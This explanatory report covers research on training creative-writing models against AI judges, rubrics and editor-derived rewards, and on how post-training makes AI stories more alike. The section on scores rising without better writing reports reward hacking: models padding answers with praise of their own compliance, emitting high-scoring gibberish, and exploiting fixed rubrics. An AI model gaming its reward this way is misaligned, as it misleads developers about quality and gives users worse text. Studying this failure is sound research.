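The caption ratings come from people who chose to visit a *New Yorker* rating page and read one-line captions for single-panel cartoons. A model trained on them may be useless for predicting what makes a teenager laugh at a meme or how long a comedian should pause. A caption about a politician may also have earned votes for reasons few readers would remember five years later.

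Averages also hide differences between readers, as a reward model's scores do. If "unfunny" counts as 1, "somewhat funny" as 2 and "funny" as 3, a caption that everyone finds somewhat funny averages 2, and so does one that half the readers find funny and half find unfunny. Someone who wants to laugh out loud might reasonably prefer the second. The individual ratings would show the split, but without information about the readers, they would not show who found the caption funny.

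The votes also provide little evidence of how quickly a joke stops being funny with repetition. Readers normally rate a caption soon after first seeing the cartoon, but a chatbot can tell the same joke to millions of people, some of whom will ask for another the next day.

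## Training experiments that replace human raters

The forum experiment with jokes used an untrained judge, and hardly anyone who read the results found them funny. Research teams have tried more careful versions on stories and other prose. Some train the judge first, some change its criteria during training, and some take the reward from professional editing. In all of these experiments, no person reads the model's drafts to score them, and only some have people read the results at the end.

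### Trained judges and a borrowed reference

Jia and colleagues built a generative reward model that compares two texts and scores both. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each draft, but these scores are meaningful only within a comparison, so each draft has to be compared with another text.

Their solution, Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization, uses one of the model's own drafts as a temporary reference. For each prompt, it works like this:

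1. The model writes a group of drafts, say 16.
2. The program picks one of them at random as the reference.
3. The judge compares each draft with the reference and scores both.
4. A draft earns +1 if it scores higher than the reference and −1 if it does not.
5. Training makes the winning drafts more likely and the losing ones less likely.

If the reference is unusually good or bad, nearly all the drafts get the same reward and the model learns little. The team therefore discards a prompt when the rewards are too lopsided, which in a group of 16 means that at least 13 drafts got the same verdict. Because every group has a new reference, the standard rises as the model improves. The team considered comparing drafts with the best one from an earlier round, but the model would soon have surpassed it.

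Jia and colleagues used this method to train two models, mostly on Chinese writing. Writing-Zero started from a base model, Qwen3-32B, and was never trained on examples of good answers. Writing-R1 started from one of the company's models that had already been trained on examples. On 211 user requests, Writing-Zero's average score rose from 1.23 to 3.84, while the same base model reached only 2.83 when trained with a conventional reward model. But these scores came from another reward model, which the team had trained on human annotations of earlier answers to the same requests.

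People compared outputs only for Writing-R1, on 166 requests. They rated it better than its starting model on 47, worse on 13 and about the same on 106. Against a version trained with the conventional reward model, they rated it better on 28, worse on 18 and about the same on 120. The first result is good evidence that the training helped. The second is much weaker evidence that it worked better than training with the conventional reward model, since a split at least as uneven as 28 to 18 would occur nearly one time in five if the two models were equally good.

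The new judge was also less accurate than the conventional reward model. On the company's test of creative and cultural writing, it chose the preferred text 57.5% of the time, compared with 64.7% for the conventional model. It had learned from far fewer preference pairs, and the team stopped its training early because training had become too slow. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Curriculum RL* that the judge still depends on human preference data.

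Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) borrowed the sampled reference for a narrower task in *Rewarding Creativity*. Their model writes the next part of a story from character profiles, the plot so far and an outline. Their judge compares two continuations, writes an analysis of qualities such as coherence, originality and emotional engagement, and then names the better one.

According to the main account of the judge's training, professional screenwriters had labeled more than 4,000 pairs of stories without giving reasons, so Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an analysis of each pair. The judge first learned to imitate the analyses of about 1,400 pairs, which had passed the same two-order check that Jia and colleagues used with Claude. The remaining pairs went into a second stage, which rewarded the judge for naming the labeled winner. This stage gave more weight to confident mistakes and less to confident correct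 verdicts. The team enlarged it with new pairs on which several models, including Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4, had all agreed in both orders.

According to an appendix to the same paper, the preference data came from machine annotations by models such as Gemini and Claude. The judge was built from both human and machine labels, so the two accounts may describe different parts of the data, but it is unclear how much the screenwriters' labels influenced the judge. Screenwriters did label the 500 pairs in the test set and explain their choices, and the judge agreed with them on 68.3% of the pairs.

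Li and colleagues then had people compare stories for 300 new prompts:

| Trained model compared with | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own starting point | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| A version trained with a conventional reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

The first row is the best evidence that training against the judge improved the stories. The win over Gemini is harder to attribute to the judge, because the 72-billion-parameter model had already been trained on about 30 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of story-related text, and to imitate some 5,000 excerpts from published novels, before any reinforcement learning. Google has since released stronger models.

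The evidence is mixed for Li and colleagues' view that their judge is useful because of its written analysis. The conventional reward model they compared it with was a weak baseline, agreeing with screenwriters only 54.1% of the time. In the experiment with Reddit stories, judges became less accurate when they had to write out their reasons.

### Generated rubrics

A rubric can replace the preference labels too, especially if a model writes it. Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Writer-R1*, gave this job to Qwen3-32B, which produced a separate rubric for each of about 19,000 writing requests. It first proposed 15 to 20 qualities that the request seemed to call for. It then merged overlapping ones until 5 to 8 were left, and finally described what a text would have to do to earn each score. During reinforcement learning, Qwen3-32B also scored the drafts, and the reward was:

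reward = points earned / points available

Suppose a rubric for a funeral speech offers 10 points for a particular memory of the dead person, 10 for suiting the audience and 16 for structure. A speech that earns 8, 7 and 8 gets 23/36, or 0.64. Going from half marks to full marks on structure adds 0.22 to the reward, while the same improvement on the memory adds only 0.14. Nobody chose to give structure more weight. The weights are partly accidental because the maximum for each quality depends on how many levels the rubric describes, and the model can choose anywhere from five to eight.

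The trained models were much smaller, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. They were first trained to imitate the best of five Qwen3-32B answers, as scored by the rubric, for each of about 15,000 requests, and then trained with reinforcement learning on the other 4,000 or so. Their input included both the request and the rubric. For new requests, another small model supplied the rubric. People chose the original collection of prompts and checked the new ones for clarity and consistency, but they did not label preferences.

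The results came mainly from WritingBench, in which a critic model scores answers to 1,000 requests that range from academic papers and legal documents to fiction and advertising. The 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.681 to 0.863 overall, and from 0.64 to 0.84 on literature and art. About three-quarters of the overall gain came from imitation, before reinforcement learning began. The same procedure reached only 0.766 when Qwen3-32B wrote each rubric in a single step.

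The trained model scored 0.863, well above the 0.788 of Qwen3-32B, which wrote its examples and rubrics and scored its drafts. Perhaps the trained model writes better than Qwen3-32B, but it may also have learned to address explicit criteria one by one, which would raise its score from a critic that uses such criteria. It was given a rubric as well, an advantage the other models apparently lacked.

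Four experts also scored anonymized answers. Their average score rose from 0.546 to 0.708 for the smaller model and from 0.592 to 0.741 for the larger one, so the gains are not just due to one critic's quirks. But the experts used the same criteria, scale and formula as the LLM judges, so their scores confirm that the trained models met the criteria better, not that the experts preferred to read their answers.

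### A rubric that changes during training

Motwani and colleagues kept the rubric but changed how training uses it. People wrote its 13 criteria for short fiction, and a frozen copy of the model from before training, Qwen3-4B in most experiments, serves as the judge. The method assumes that recognizing a good story is easier than writing one. To test this, the researchers had the model, before training, write several stories for a prompt and pick its favorite. GPT-5.2 preferred these favorites to stories produced without this selection step, and the advantage grew as the model had more stories to choose from.

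Training starts with a single criterion, whether the story does what the prompt asks. Every 100 steps, the program adds another, such as a coherent plot, believable characters or, last of all, originality. The model writes eight stories for each prompt, and the judge compares them in pairs on each criterion in use. A story's win rate on a criterion is the share of the other seven that it beats. Once there are at least two criteria, the reward is:

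reward = ½ × win rate on the newest criterion + ½ × average win rate on the earlier ones

At step 250, for example, three criteria are in use. Suppose a story beats six of the other seven on character, the newest criterion, four on plot and three on following the prompt. Its win rate is 6/7 on character and averages 3.5/7 on the other two criteria, so its reward is the mean of those figures, about 0.68. Eight stories form 28 pairs, and each pair needs a verdict on every criterion, so each prompt requires 364 verdicts once all 13 criteria are in use. Collecting that many from a panel of human readers would be too expensive, but a language model can supply them affordably.

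The researchers give a mathematical reason for judging one criterion at a time. An overall verdict combines differences in originality with differences in plot, style and everything else. If 13 criteria have equal weight and the stories are closely matched, one overall verdict carries only about 1/169 as much information about originality as a verdict on originality alone. A model that gets only the overall verdict needs many examples to learn which quality earned the reward.

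Three professionals with creative writing experience then compared the trained model's stories with the untrained model's. Each judged 500 pairs without knowing which model wrote which story, and they preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the comparisons, and longer stories had no advantage. The training used no human preference labels, so this result is stronger evidence that human raters can be replaced in training than any score from an LLM judge.

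The improvement started from a low baseline, though. The untrained model has only 4 billion parameters, and with GPT-5.2 as the judge, the trained version still lost to an untrained 14-billion-parameter model from the same family about 72% of the time. People also did not test the changing rubric itself. The evidence that it beats a fixed rubric comes from LLM judges, and much of the gain they measured came from switching to pairwise comparisons. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, training with a fixed rubric and absolute scores produced a 57.5% win rate against the untrained model. Switching to pairwise comparisons raised the win rate to 69.6%, and adding the criteria gradually raised it to 73.9%. Random orders of the criteria did at least as well as the researchers' planned order.

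The LLM judges also sometimes disagreed with one another. On another benchmark, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 gave the model a higher rubric score after training, while Claude Opus 4.5 gave it a slightly lower one, 40.0 instead of 40.8. Yet Claude chose the trained model's stories in 59.2% of direct comparisons.

### When the score rises and the writing does not improve

Reward exploitation, which researchers usually call reward hacking, occurs when a model raises its score through features that its judge rewards and readers do not value. Motwani and colleagues derive a formula that helps to explain when this happens. Take two drafts of the same story and let the judge pick one. Compared with picking at random, the average gain in quality is:

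gain = average difference in quality × (judge's accuracy − 0.5)

Accuracy here means how often the judge picks the better draft, with more weight on pairs that differ more in quality. If two drafts typically differ by 0.2 on a quality scale from 0 to 1 and the judge is right 60% of the time, its picks score 0.02 higher on average than random picks. In an idealized version of the training, a small step improves the model's writing in proportion to this gain.

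Training stops helping if the drafts become equally good or bad, or if the judge can no longer tell them apart. If the judge is right less than half the time, training makes the writing worse even as the judge's scores go up. At 45% accuracy, for example, the gain is −0.01. A judge that is fairly accurate at the start can fall below 50% because the drafts change during training and it may be wrong more often about the new ones. This could be why Jia and colleagues got better results from their less accurate judge. Many scattered errors may do less harm than fewer errors that all favor something the model can easily produce.

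When Jia and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B against their conventional reward model, the model began to add long explanations of how well its answers met the user's requirements. These explanations were equal to about 22% of the average length of its answers, compared with under 5% for Writing-Zero, and its answers were about 45% longer than Writing-Zero's. The reward model had apparently learned to give credit for such explanations, even though a user who asks for a funeral speech, for example, has no use for them.

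The same model sometimes produced unreadable gibberish, but it scored 8.87 out of 10 on WritingBench, higher than every other model the team tested, including DeepSeek-R1 at 8.55 and Writing-Zero at 8.29. The team's own evaluation reward model, trained on human annotations, ranked it well below both. A high WritingBench score is therefore not enough to show that people would want to read the text. This also matters for Writer-R1, whose main results come from WritingBench, although there is no sign that Writer-R1 writes gibberish and its expert scores suggest it does not.

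Motwani and colleagues found that models trained with a fixed rubric learned to exploit it. The training reward climbed almost to its maximum, but GPT-5.2's evaluations showed no consistent improvement over the untrained model. The stories repeated phrases more often, and some contained stray characters. One described a reporter who "had covered small-town oddities for", followed by a string of underscores and symbols. When the researchers trained models on a single criterion, such as plot coherence or character development, scores on that criterion kept rising, but the overall quality of the stories peaked after about 100 steps and then fell. They therefore add a new criterion every 100 steps.

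Pairwise rewards prevent a model from raising every draft's reward at once by adding praise for itself, because the average win rate in any group of drafts is always one-half. The model can still learn a trick that helps a draft beat others without it. Because the average reward stays constant, developers also need another way to tell whether the writing is getting better or worse.

A judge may also reward a style that good readers would mark down. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which a language model compares a paragraph by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux with its own version of the scene. Ernaux describes a dinner at a restaurant in Tours where the staff treat her and her father with contempt. In the model's version, the narrator announces "the precise moment when social class became visible to me". The model preferred its own version, praised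 its emotional depth and called Ernaux's descriptions literal. The example involved no training, but a writing model trained on this judge's preferences would probably learn to announce its themes.

The rubric used by Motwani and colleagues includes a criterion that asks whether a story avoids spelling out its message. The criterion took effect at step 600 of 1,300. Yet in a sample story from the trained model, a government minister tells a young envoy, "Understanding is not a bridge. It is a mirror." The untrained model's version ends with a similar maxim about diplomacy, so the habit existed before training and training did not remove it. The judge, a copy of the same model, may not have recognized a maxim as a fault.

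### Rewards learned from editors' changes

An editor's changes provide more information than a choice between two texts because they show which words were wrong and what should replace them. The edited version is normally better than the original, so each edited paragraph also supplies a preference pair. Chakrabarty, who led the experiment on imitating prize-winning authors, had earlier helped collect 1,282 paragraphs of fiction and nonfiction written by language models and edited by professional writers. The editors made about eight changes to each paragraph and scored it from 1 to 10 before and after editing.

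Chakrabarty and colleagues used 1,000 of these paragraphs to train reward models. Their best one learned both to tell the edited version from the original and to predict the scores. They then trained two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, to edit in the way that the professionals had. The complete procedure has four steps:

1. A language model writes a first draft.
2. The editing model lists weak phrases, such as clichés and needless explanations, rewrites each one and puts the replacements into the draft.
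3. It repeats this until there are 20 edited versions.
4. The reward model scores all 20 and keeps the best.

The reward only selects among finished texts, and the model that writes them is not trained on it. This limits exploitation, because 20 ordinary edits of one draft are unlikely to include one that scores well but reads terribly. It also means the experiment does not show what would happen if a model were trained against this reward for a thousand steps.

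Nine professional writers evaluated edits to 100 drafts of fiction, nonfiction and marketing copy. For each draft, three of them ranked the original, a randomly chosen edit and the edit with the highest score. The highest-scoring edit had an average rank of 1.58, the random edit 2.09 and the original 2.26, so choosing the best edit made more difference than editing alone, though both helped.

Writers also agreed with the reward more often when the difference between two versions' scores was larger. They preferred the higher-scoring version 55% of the time, little better than chance, when the scores differed by half a point or less, and 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. A developer could rely on the reward when the difference is large and ask a person when it is small. At the rate the researchers paid, a writer's ranking of three versions cost $10.

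This method relies on human taste for the edits, the scores and the final ranking. In one experiment, the researchers assigned some of the scores themselves. The reward model's training data had included only AI paragraphs and their edited versions, so they added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, each with a score of 10, and 80 by writing students who had published in literary magazines, each with a score of 7.5. The reward model then gave writing by other award-winning authors a median score of 8.9, and gave writing by language models median scores of 4.8 to 6.6 when the prompts had little detail. This shows that the reward model could extend the researchers' ranking to new authors, but it is not independent evidence that the ranking is right.

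The reward may also depend partly on whether a text sounds like AI. In one set of the researchers' writing-preference benchmark, the better text was always human and the worse one always AI, and the reward was nearly perfect at choosing between them. It did no better than chance at matching ordinary users' votes between AI answers. An AI detector that was not trained to judge quality did equally well on the first set. A reward that penalizes AI mannerisms is useful to a developer who wants less clichéd prose, but it would be less useful for choosing between two stories without those mannerisms.

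### Rewards from prediction

Published books can supply a reward with no ratings or edits at all. In next-chapter prediction, a model reads about a novel up to a certain point and writes a plan for the next chapter. A program then measures how well a language model can predict the author's real chapter with the plan and without it:

reward = average log-probability of the real chapter's words with the plan − the same average without it

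If each word typically has a probability of 1 in 12 without the plan and 1 in 11 with it, the reward is ln 12 − ln 11, or about 0.09. A plan in which the widow sells the house gets a higher reward if she does sell it in the book, because the plan then makes the book's words about estate agents and moving boxes easier to predict.

This is close to a verifiable reward, since a program computes it without anyone judging the writing. But it measures the prediction, not the quality of the plan. If the author had the widow burn the house down, a plan in which she sells it may get no reward, even if it would have led to an equally good chapter. The reward may also be misleading if the model has memorized the book, because it can then recall the plot instead of working out what should happen. The method still depends on the taste of the author, the editors who published the book and whoever chose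 it for the training set. Readers would also have to judge whether better predictions lead to better chapters.

Motwani and colleagues tested a related bonus that uses no human text. It rewards a story for making the model's other stories for the same prompt easier to predict, on the theory that a useful example captures something general. Adding both this bonus and one for unusual stories to their method lowered its win rate over the untrained model, as judged by GPT-5.2, from 73.9% to 66.0% on one test and from 69.3% to 51.1% on another, although two rubric scores rose slightly. The prediction bonus was not the only cause of the drop, because the bonus for unusual stories did even worse by itself. Still, the experiment gives little reason to think that predictability among a model's own stories indicates their quality.

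### Where people remain

| Method | Source of the reward | Where human preferences enter | Who judged the final outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing-Zero and Writing-R1 | Trained judge that compares each draft with a sampled one | Preference pairs behind the judge and the evaluation model | Automatic scorers for both; people also compared Writing-R1's answers on 166 requests |
| Rewarding Creativity | Trained judge that explains its verdict | Screenwriters' labels, in an unclear proportion; published novels | People, on 300 prompts |
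| Writer-R1 | Points earned on a rubric that a model wrote | Indirectly, through the model that wrote and applied the rubrics | LLM judges; four experts using the same criteria |
| Rubric Curriculum RL | Win rate against the model's other drafts, by criterion | The 13 criteria; indirectly, through the model used as judge | LLM judges; three professionals in blind comparisons |
| Edit-based reward (selection only) | Reward model trained on edited paragraphs | Professionals' edits and scores | Nine professional writers |
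| Prediction bonus | How far one draft helps to predict the others | Through the rubric reward it was added to | LLM judges |

The claim that these methods remove the need for people is best supported for training labels. Rubric Curriculum RL needed no human labels for training, and people preferred its stories in a blind test. However, its judge was an ordinary chat model whose post-training may have included human preferences. The researchers also relied on their own sense of good fiction to write the 13 criteria, though this takes far less work than producing thousands of labels.

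The methods that rely most on human labels are not clearly obsolete. Rewarding Creativity used screenwriters' choices and published novels to train a model that beat a strong commercial model in human comparisons, while the model from Rubric Curriculum RL has only beaten the small model it started from in such comparisons. The two experiments used models of very different sizes and different kinds of prompts, so these results do not show that the labels made the difference. A fair test would train two copies of one model, one against a rubric and the other against new human choices between its drafts, and have readers who wrote neither the rubric nor the labels compare the stories.

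Such a test would also need human readers, as the existing ones did. Rubric Curriculum RL used no human judgments during training but 1,500 afterwards. The only other evidence came from three language models, two of which raised the model's rubric score while the third lowered it.

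## How much variety post-training removes from stories

Homogenization is a loss of variety across outputs, so it is visible only in a collection of texts. There are three kinds. A single model may write much the same story every time someone asks for one. Models from different companies may write similar stories. And people who write with AI may produce stories more alike than those they would have written alone.

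Models can each be repetitive without resembling one another. If every company's model returned to a different plot, a reader could still find variety by switching between models, but switching would not help if they all returned to the same one.

### One model at four stages of training

*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of OLMo 32B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, to see what post-training does to fiction. The four are the base model and the versions after imitation training, after DPO, and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

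Each version continued stories from their openings. Most of the stories, 3,023 of them, appeared in *The New Yorker* between 1945 and 2019. Another 230 came from Tell Me a Story, a collection that 28 recruited writers produced in workshops, and 100 came from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. The researchers cut each story at four points, from 40% to 90% of the way through, and collected five continuations from each version at each cut. They compared these with the author's ending.

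Their main measure is how unevenly a story moves from one subject to another. They turned every sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that places sentences with similar meanings close together, and measured the distance from each sentence to the next. A story that stays in a kitchen for five sentences and then leaps to a courtroom ten years later has several small jumps and one large one. The measure is:

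unevenness = standard deviation of the jumps / average jump

In the *New Yorker* authors' endings, the average jump between sentences was 1.133 and the standard deviation was 0.117, a ratio of about 0.10. For the fully trained model, the average was 1.167 and the standard deviation was 0.095, a ratio of about 0.08. The model's jumps were therefore slightly larger than the authors' but varied less. Sentence order also matters, since shuffling the sentences lowered the human figure by 0.023 and the model's by only 0.005.

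The table gives the results for the *New Yorker* stories. The last column shows how much style varied among a version's five continuations of the same opening, compared with the base model.

| Text | Unevenness | Below human level | Sentences with conflict, surprise or curiosity | Variety among five continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ending | 0.105 | – | 41.0% | – |
| Base model | 0.096 | 8.0% | 79.2% | 1.00 |
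| After imitation training | 0.089 | 15.1% | 36.6% | 0.83 |
| After DPO | 0.081 | 22.2% | 22.0% | 0.37 |
| After verifiable rewards | 0.081 | 22.2% | 20.7% | 0.43 |

The base model falls 8% short of the human level on unevenness. Imitation training and DPO each widen that gap by about seven percentage points, and the last stage doesn't change it. But the base model was given only the opening of the story, while the other versions were also instructed to continue it in the same style and voice, so the first step changed the prompt as well as the model.

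The researchers therefore ran a control in which the base model also got the instruction, as plain text. On matched *New Yorker* stories, its unevenness rose from 0.093 to 0.100, almost the same as the 0.101 for the human endings. On the other two sources, it was also about level with the human endings. The base model's shortfall may therefore be largely due to the missing instruction. From the control's 0.100, the *New Yorker* figure fell to 0.086 after imitation training and 0.079 after DPO, so about two-thirds of the loss came before any preference tuning. The proportion was similar for StoryStar, and imitation training accounted for all of the loss for Tell Me a Story. The control still lacked the special chat format that the later versions used, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of training.

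Preference tuning had a larger effect on the other two measures. After imitation training, the share of sentences with conflict, surprise or curiosity was close to the human level, but DPO cut it from 36.6% to 22.0%. DPO also reduced the variety among the five continuations by more than half. This is the clearest evidence that preference tuning makes a single model more repetitive, because it compares two versions of one model, with the same instructions and similar output length, rather than one model with hundreds of authors. It does not show that human taste caused the repetition, since preference pairs can record a machine's choices, as those made for Tulu 3 did.

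One could argue that post-training improves stories as a good editor would, by cutting some of the base model's excess emotion. Li, Zhu and colleagues reject this, partly on the grounds that the fully trained model ends up further from human writing than the base model was on each type of emotion. Their figures support that claim only for neutral sentences, and only by a small margin. Neutral sentences made up 28.7% of the human endings, 13.2% of the base model's and 45.1% of the final model's. For conflict, the shares were 20.0%, 46.7% and 7.7%, so the final model was closer to human writing than the base model was.

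Their other argument, that post-training does not teach the model to write like *The New Yorker*, is better. Professional editors worked on the *New Yorker* stories, which had the most conflict, surprise and curiosity of the three sources. The final model's continuations fell furthest short of these stories, by about 20 percentage points, compared with 7 for Tell Me a Story and 6 for StoryStar. The final model also wrote in nearly the same style whichever source the opening came from, although it was instructed to keep the story's tone.

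Other models changed in the same direction. In the Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B families, the fully trained version moved more evenly between subjects and wrote fewer emotionally charged sentences than the base version. The emotion figures depend on a classifier that agreed with GPT-5.5's labels on only 66% of test sentences, though it made mistakes on human and machine text alike. No readers took part, so we don't know whether people would notice or mind the difference between unevenness scores of 0.105 and 0.081.

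The researchers do not claim to know which training data caused the changes. Raters may have preferred conventional stories, or the examples used for imitation training may have contained too much practical prose. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Elias and the lighthouse

The Allen Institute publishes OLMo's training data, so researchers can search it for the source of a particular pattern in the model's output. Hamilton and Mimno (2026) did this in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* for a pattern that several companies' models share. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small OLMo model five bare requests, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", 1,000 times each, which produced 20,000 stories in all.

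At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. The words were three names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven occupations (keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor) and "lighthouse", which appeared in 51.2% of the stories. Claude gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". These results show both repetition within models and similarity between them.

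The models did not get this habit by copying how often the words occur in published fiction. "Elias" appeared 2,428 times per million words in the generated stories and 2.7 times per million in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. The words were also rare in the web text used to train OLMo's base model. They were more common in the 78,958 stories that Hamilton and Mimno found in its post-training data, and their share rose from stage to stage:

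| Stage | Stories in the training data | Stories with at least one of the 11 words |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation training | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| DPO (chosen texts only) | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

The rise fits the idea that the later stages matter most, but even 10.9% is far below 88.3%. A model that used the words as often as its training stories did would mention one of them in at most about one story in ten. Most of the training stories were about other things, including Japanese cartoons, video games and sex. Training must have amplified a few thousand examples, or something about the request must have made the model draw on them.

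The overall shares leave both possibilities open. Many of the training stories probably answered detailed requests, such as one for a scene with two particular video game characters, whereas the 20,000 test stories answered requests that specified no subject. Lighthouses may have been much more common among training stories that answered equally vague requests. The effect of DPO also depends on how often the words appeared in the rejected stories. If 8% of those stories also contained one of the words, the pairs would do little to make the model use them more, but if only 1% did, the pairs would push it towards lighthouses.

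Hamilton and Mimno suggest another explanation. Post-training may teach models to avoid copyrighted characters and sexual content, which would rule out many of the stories they have seen and leave harmless ones about clockmakers and lighthouse keepers. This is plausible, since a character like Elias is unlikely to offend anyone, but they did not test it. They also could not inspect the training data for the Claude, Gemini and GPT models. The 88.3% figure does not describe ordinary use, where people usually say what they want the story to be about. They report similar behavior with more complex prompts and larger models, but did not measure it in their 20,000 stories.

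### Similarity between models

More detailed prompts leave models less room to reuse the same plot. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) used such prompts to compare AI fiction with published fiction. They took 10,272 short stories from published books and had Gemini 2.5 Flash infer a prompt from each. Five models then wrote their own versions: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The stories averaged nearly 5,000 words, roughly ten times the length of the excerpts and Reddit stories in earlier experiments.

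Another model, GPT-5.1, compared sample stories and proposed questions about how they were built, such as how often a story jumps in time. The team kept 304 questions, and Gemini 3 Flash answered them for every story. People checked 240 of the answers and mostly agreed with them.

The AI stories were tidier than the published ones. The narrator explained the theme in 77% of them, compared with 52% of the published stories, and 79% had no subplots, compared with 57%. Human authors used more flashbacks and more often left their protagonists morally ambiguous. But the AI stories named emotions outright less often (8% compared with 29%) and usually expressed them through bodily sensations, such as a tightening chest.

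The five models also resembled one another more than any of them resembled the human authors. The researchers represented each story as a point based on its answers, then averaged the points for each source. The average distance was 4.3 between two models and 6.6 between a model and the human authors. Even the two least similar models were slightly closer to each other than the human authors were to the nearest model. Each model's stories still had distinctive features. GPT used gossip to move the plot in 64% of its stories, more than any other source, and events in Claude's stories built up less than in those from any other source.

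Changing the phrasing does not remove this similarity. Russell and colleagues had Gemini rewrite clichés and other weak phrases in 278 of its own stories, guided by examples from professional writers. A program that detects AI stories from their narrative choices scored 95.5 out of 100 before the rewriting and 93.9 after. A reward for avoiding clichés might therefore improve a story's sentences without changing its single plot or explained theme.

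The finding that human stories are more varied needs more caution. The human stories were about a fifth more spread out around their average than a typical model's stories, but they came from many authors, while each model is in effect one author. The researchers also report that the human version was the rarest of the six in 57.8% of cases, compared with 16.7% by chance. They measured rarity by distance to the 25 most similar stories in the whole collection. AI wrote five-sixths of that collection, so an AI story had many more potential neighbors than a human one, which would make human stories look rarer even if they were no more original. The experiment also included no base models, so it cannot show how much of the similarity comes from post-training.

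*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known claim about similarity between models. The researchers took 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations, such as requests for mottos, product descriptions and metaphors, and collected 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models. They measured similarity by comparing embeddings of whole answers, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction and about 0 means the answers are unrelated. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave exactly the same motto when asked to write one for a page about success and wealth.

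Whether 0.8 is high depends on how similar varied answers to the same request normally are. Jiang and colleagues noted that answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but even two very different metaphors about time are both short, figurative and about time. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore examined pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and found that between 20% and 32% of them also scored above 0.8. Answers in the original experiment scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so they were still unusually similar, but much less so than the comparison with unrelated requests implied.

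Schaeffer and colleagues also disputed the main example, in which metaphors about time seemed to form two groups, one about rivers and one about weavers. They collected 750 new answers from 15 more recent models and had Claude Fable 5 label each comparison. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers. Weavers appeared in only 13.6%, less often than sculptors or pickpockets, and many other images appeared more rarely. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried. A version of *Artificial Hivemind* now describes the groups only as "visually prominent regions" of a plot and says that unrelated answers are not a matched baseline.

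The correction changes the description of the models' answers more than it reduces the concern about repetition. If 80.5% of answers mention a river, two answers picked at random will both mention one about 65% of the time. In the original researchers' data from 43 open models, 90.2% of answers mentioned a river, so two random answers would both mention one about 81% of the time. But time as a river is one of the oldest metaphors, and neither team asked a group of people for a metaphor about time, so nobody can say whether the models repeat themselves more than people would.

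### People who write with AI

Writers can reject a model's suggestions and write about something else, so a repetitive model won't necessarily make their stories repetitive. In 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser tested this by giving writers story ideas from AI. According to *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026), readers rated the AI-assisted stories as more creative, but the stories were also more similar to one another. Each writer therefore had a reason to accept the help, even though it made the stories less varied as a group.

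Vishakh Padmakumar and He He had earlier tried to separate the effect of post-training from the effect of using any model. According to *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), their experiment compared argumentative essays that people wrote with a base model, with InstructGPT and alone. Li, Zhu and colleagues cite it as evidence that models trained to follow instructions reduce variety in both wording and content. This comparison is the most relevant to whether post-training is to blame, but it tested essays rather than stories, and its models are now several generations old.

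People undo some of the sameness when they edit AI drafts. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) reports two studies of AI-assisted writing. On 19 of 28 embedding tests, AI-assisted texts were significantly more similar to one another than texts people wrote alone. The AI's first drafts were even more alike, on average 43% more similar than the AI-assisted texts people finally submitted. Participants who edited short stories changed the wording more than the underlying narrative. Rewriting the clichés in Gemini's stories also left the narrative alone.

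The effect depends on which part of the work a person does. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) divided story writing into six steps: a plan, a draft and two rounds of review and revision. For some stories a different person did each step, for some GPT-4 Turbo did everything, and for others people took over one role and GPT-4 Turbo did the rest. The experiment had 333 participants and produced 427 stories and revisions from four prompts. A separate group of 227 people, none chosen for expertise, rated the stories for creativity from 1 to 7.

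The researchers measured variety as one minus the average similarity between a story and others written from the same prompt in the same way. Across all drafts, the all-human stories scored 0.53 for variety and 4.35 for creativity, while the all-AI stories scored 0.19 and 5.10. Two of the AI chains independently produced stories about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter.

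Variety in the finished stories depended on the person's role:

| What people did | Variety of the finished stories |
|---|---|
| Reviewed | 0.21 |
| Wrote the draft | 0.28 |
| Planned | 0.36 |
| Revised | 0.40 |

People who only reviewed made almost no difference, because GPT-4 Turbo tended to ignore their advice. Having people revise added the most variety, and no model could change the text afterwards, but the average creativity rating was lower, at 4.54. The researchers recommend having people plan, because planning added nearly as much variety and kept creativity close to the all-AI level. The model's revisions also preserved human plans better than human drafts. GPT-4 Turbo mostly reworded and elaborated on what it received, so it kept a planned plot, whereas people revising a story were more likely to remove or replace parts of it.

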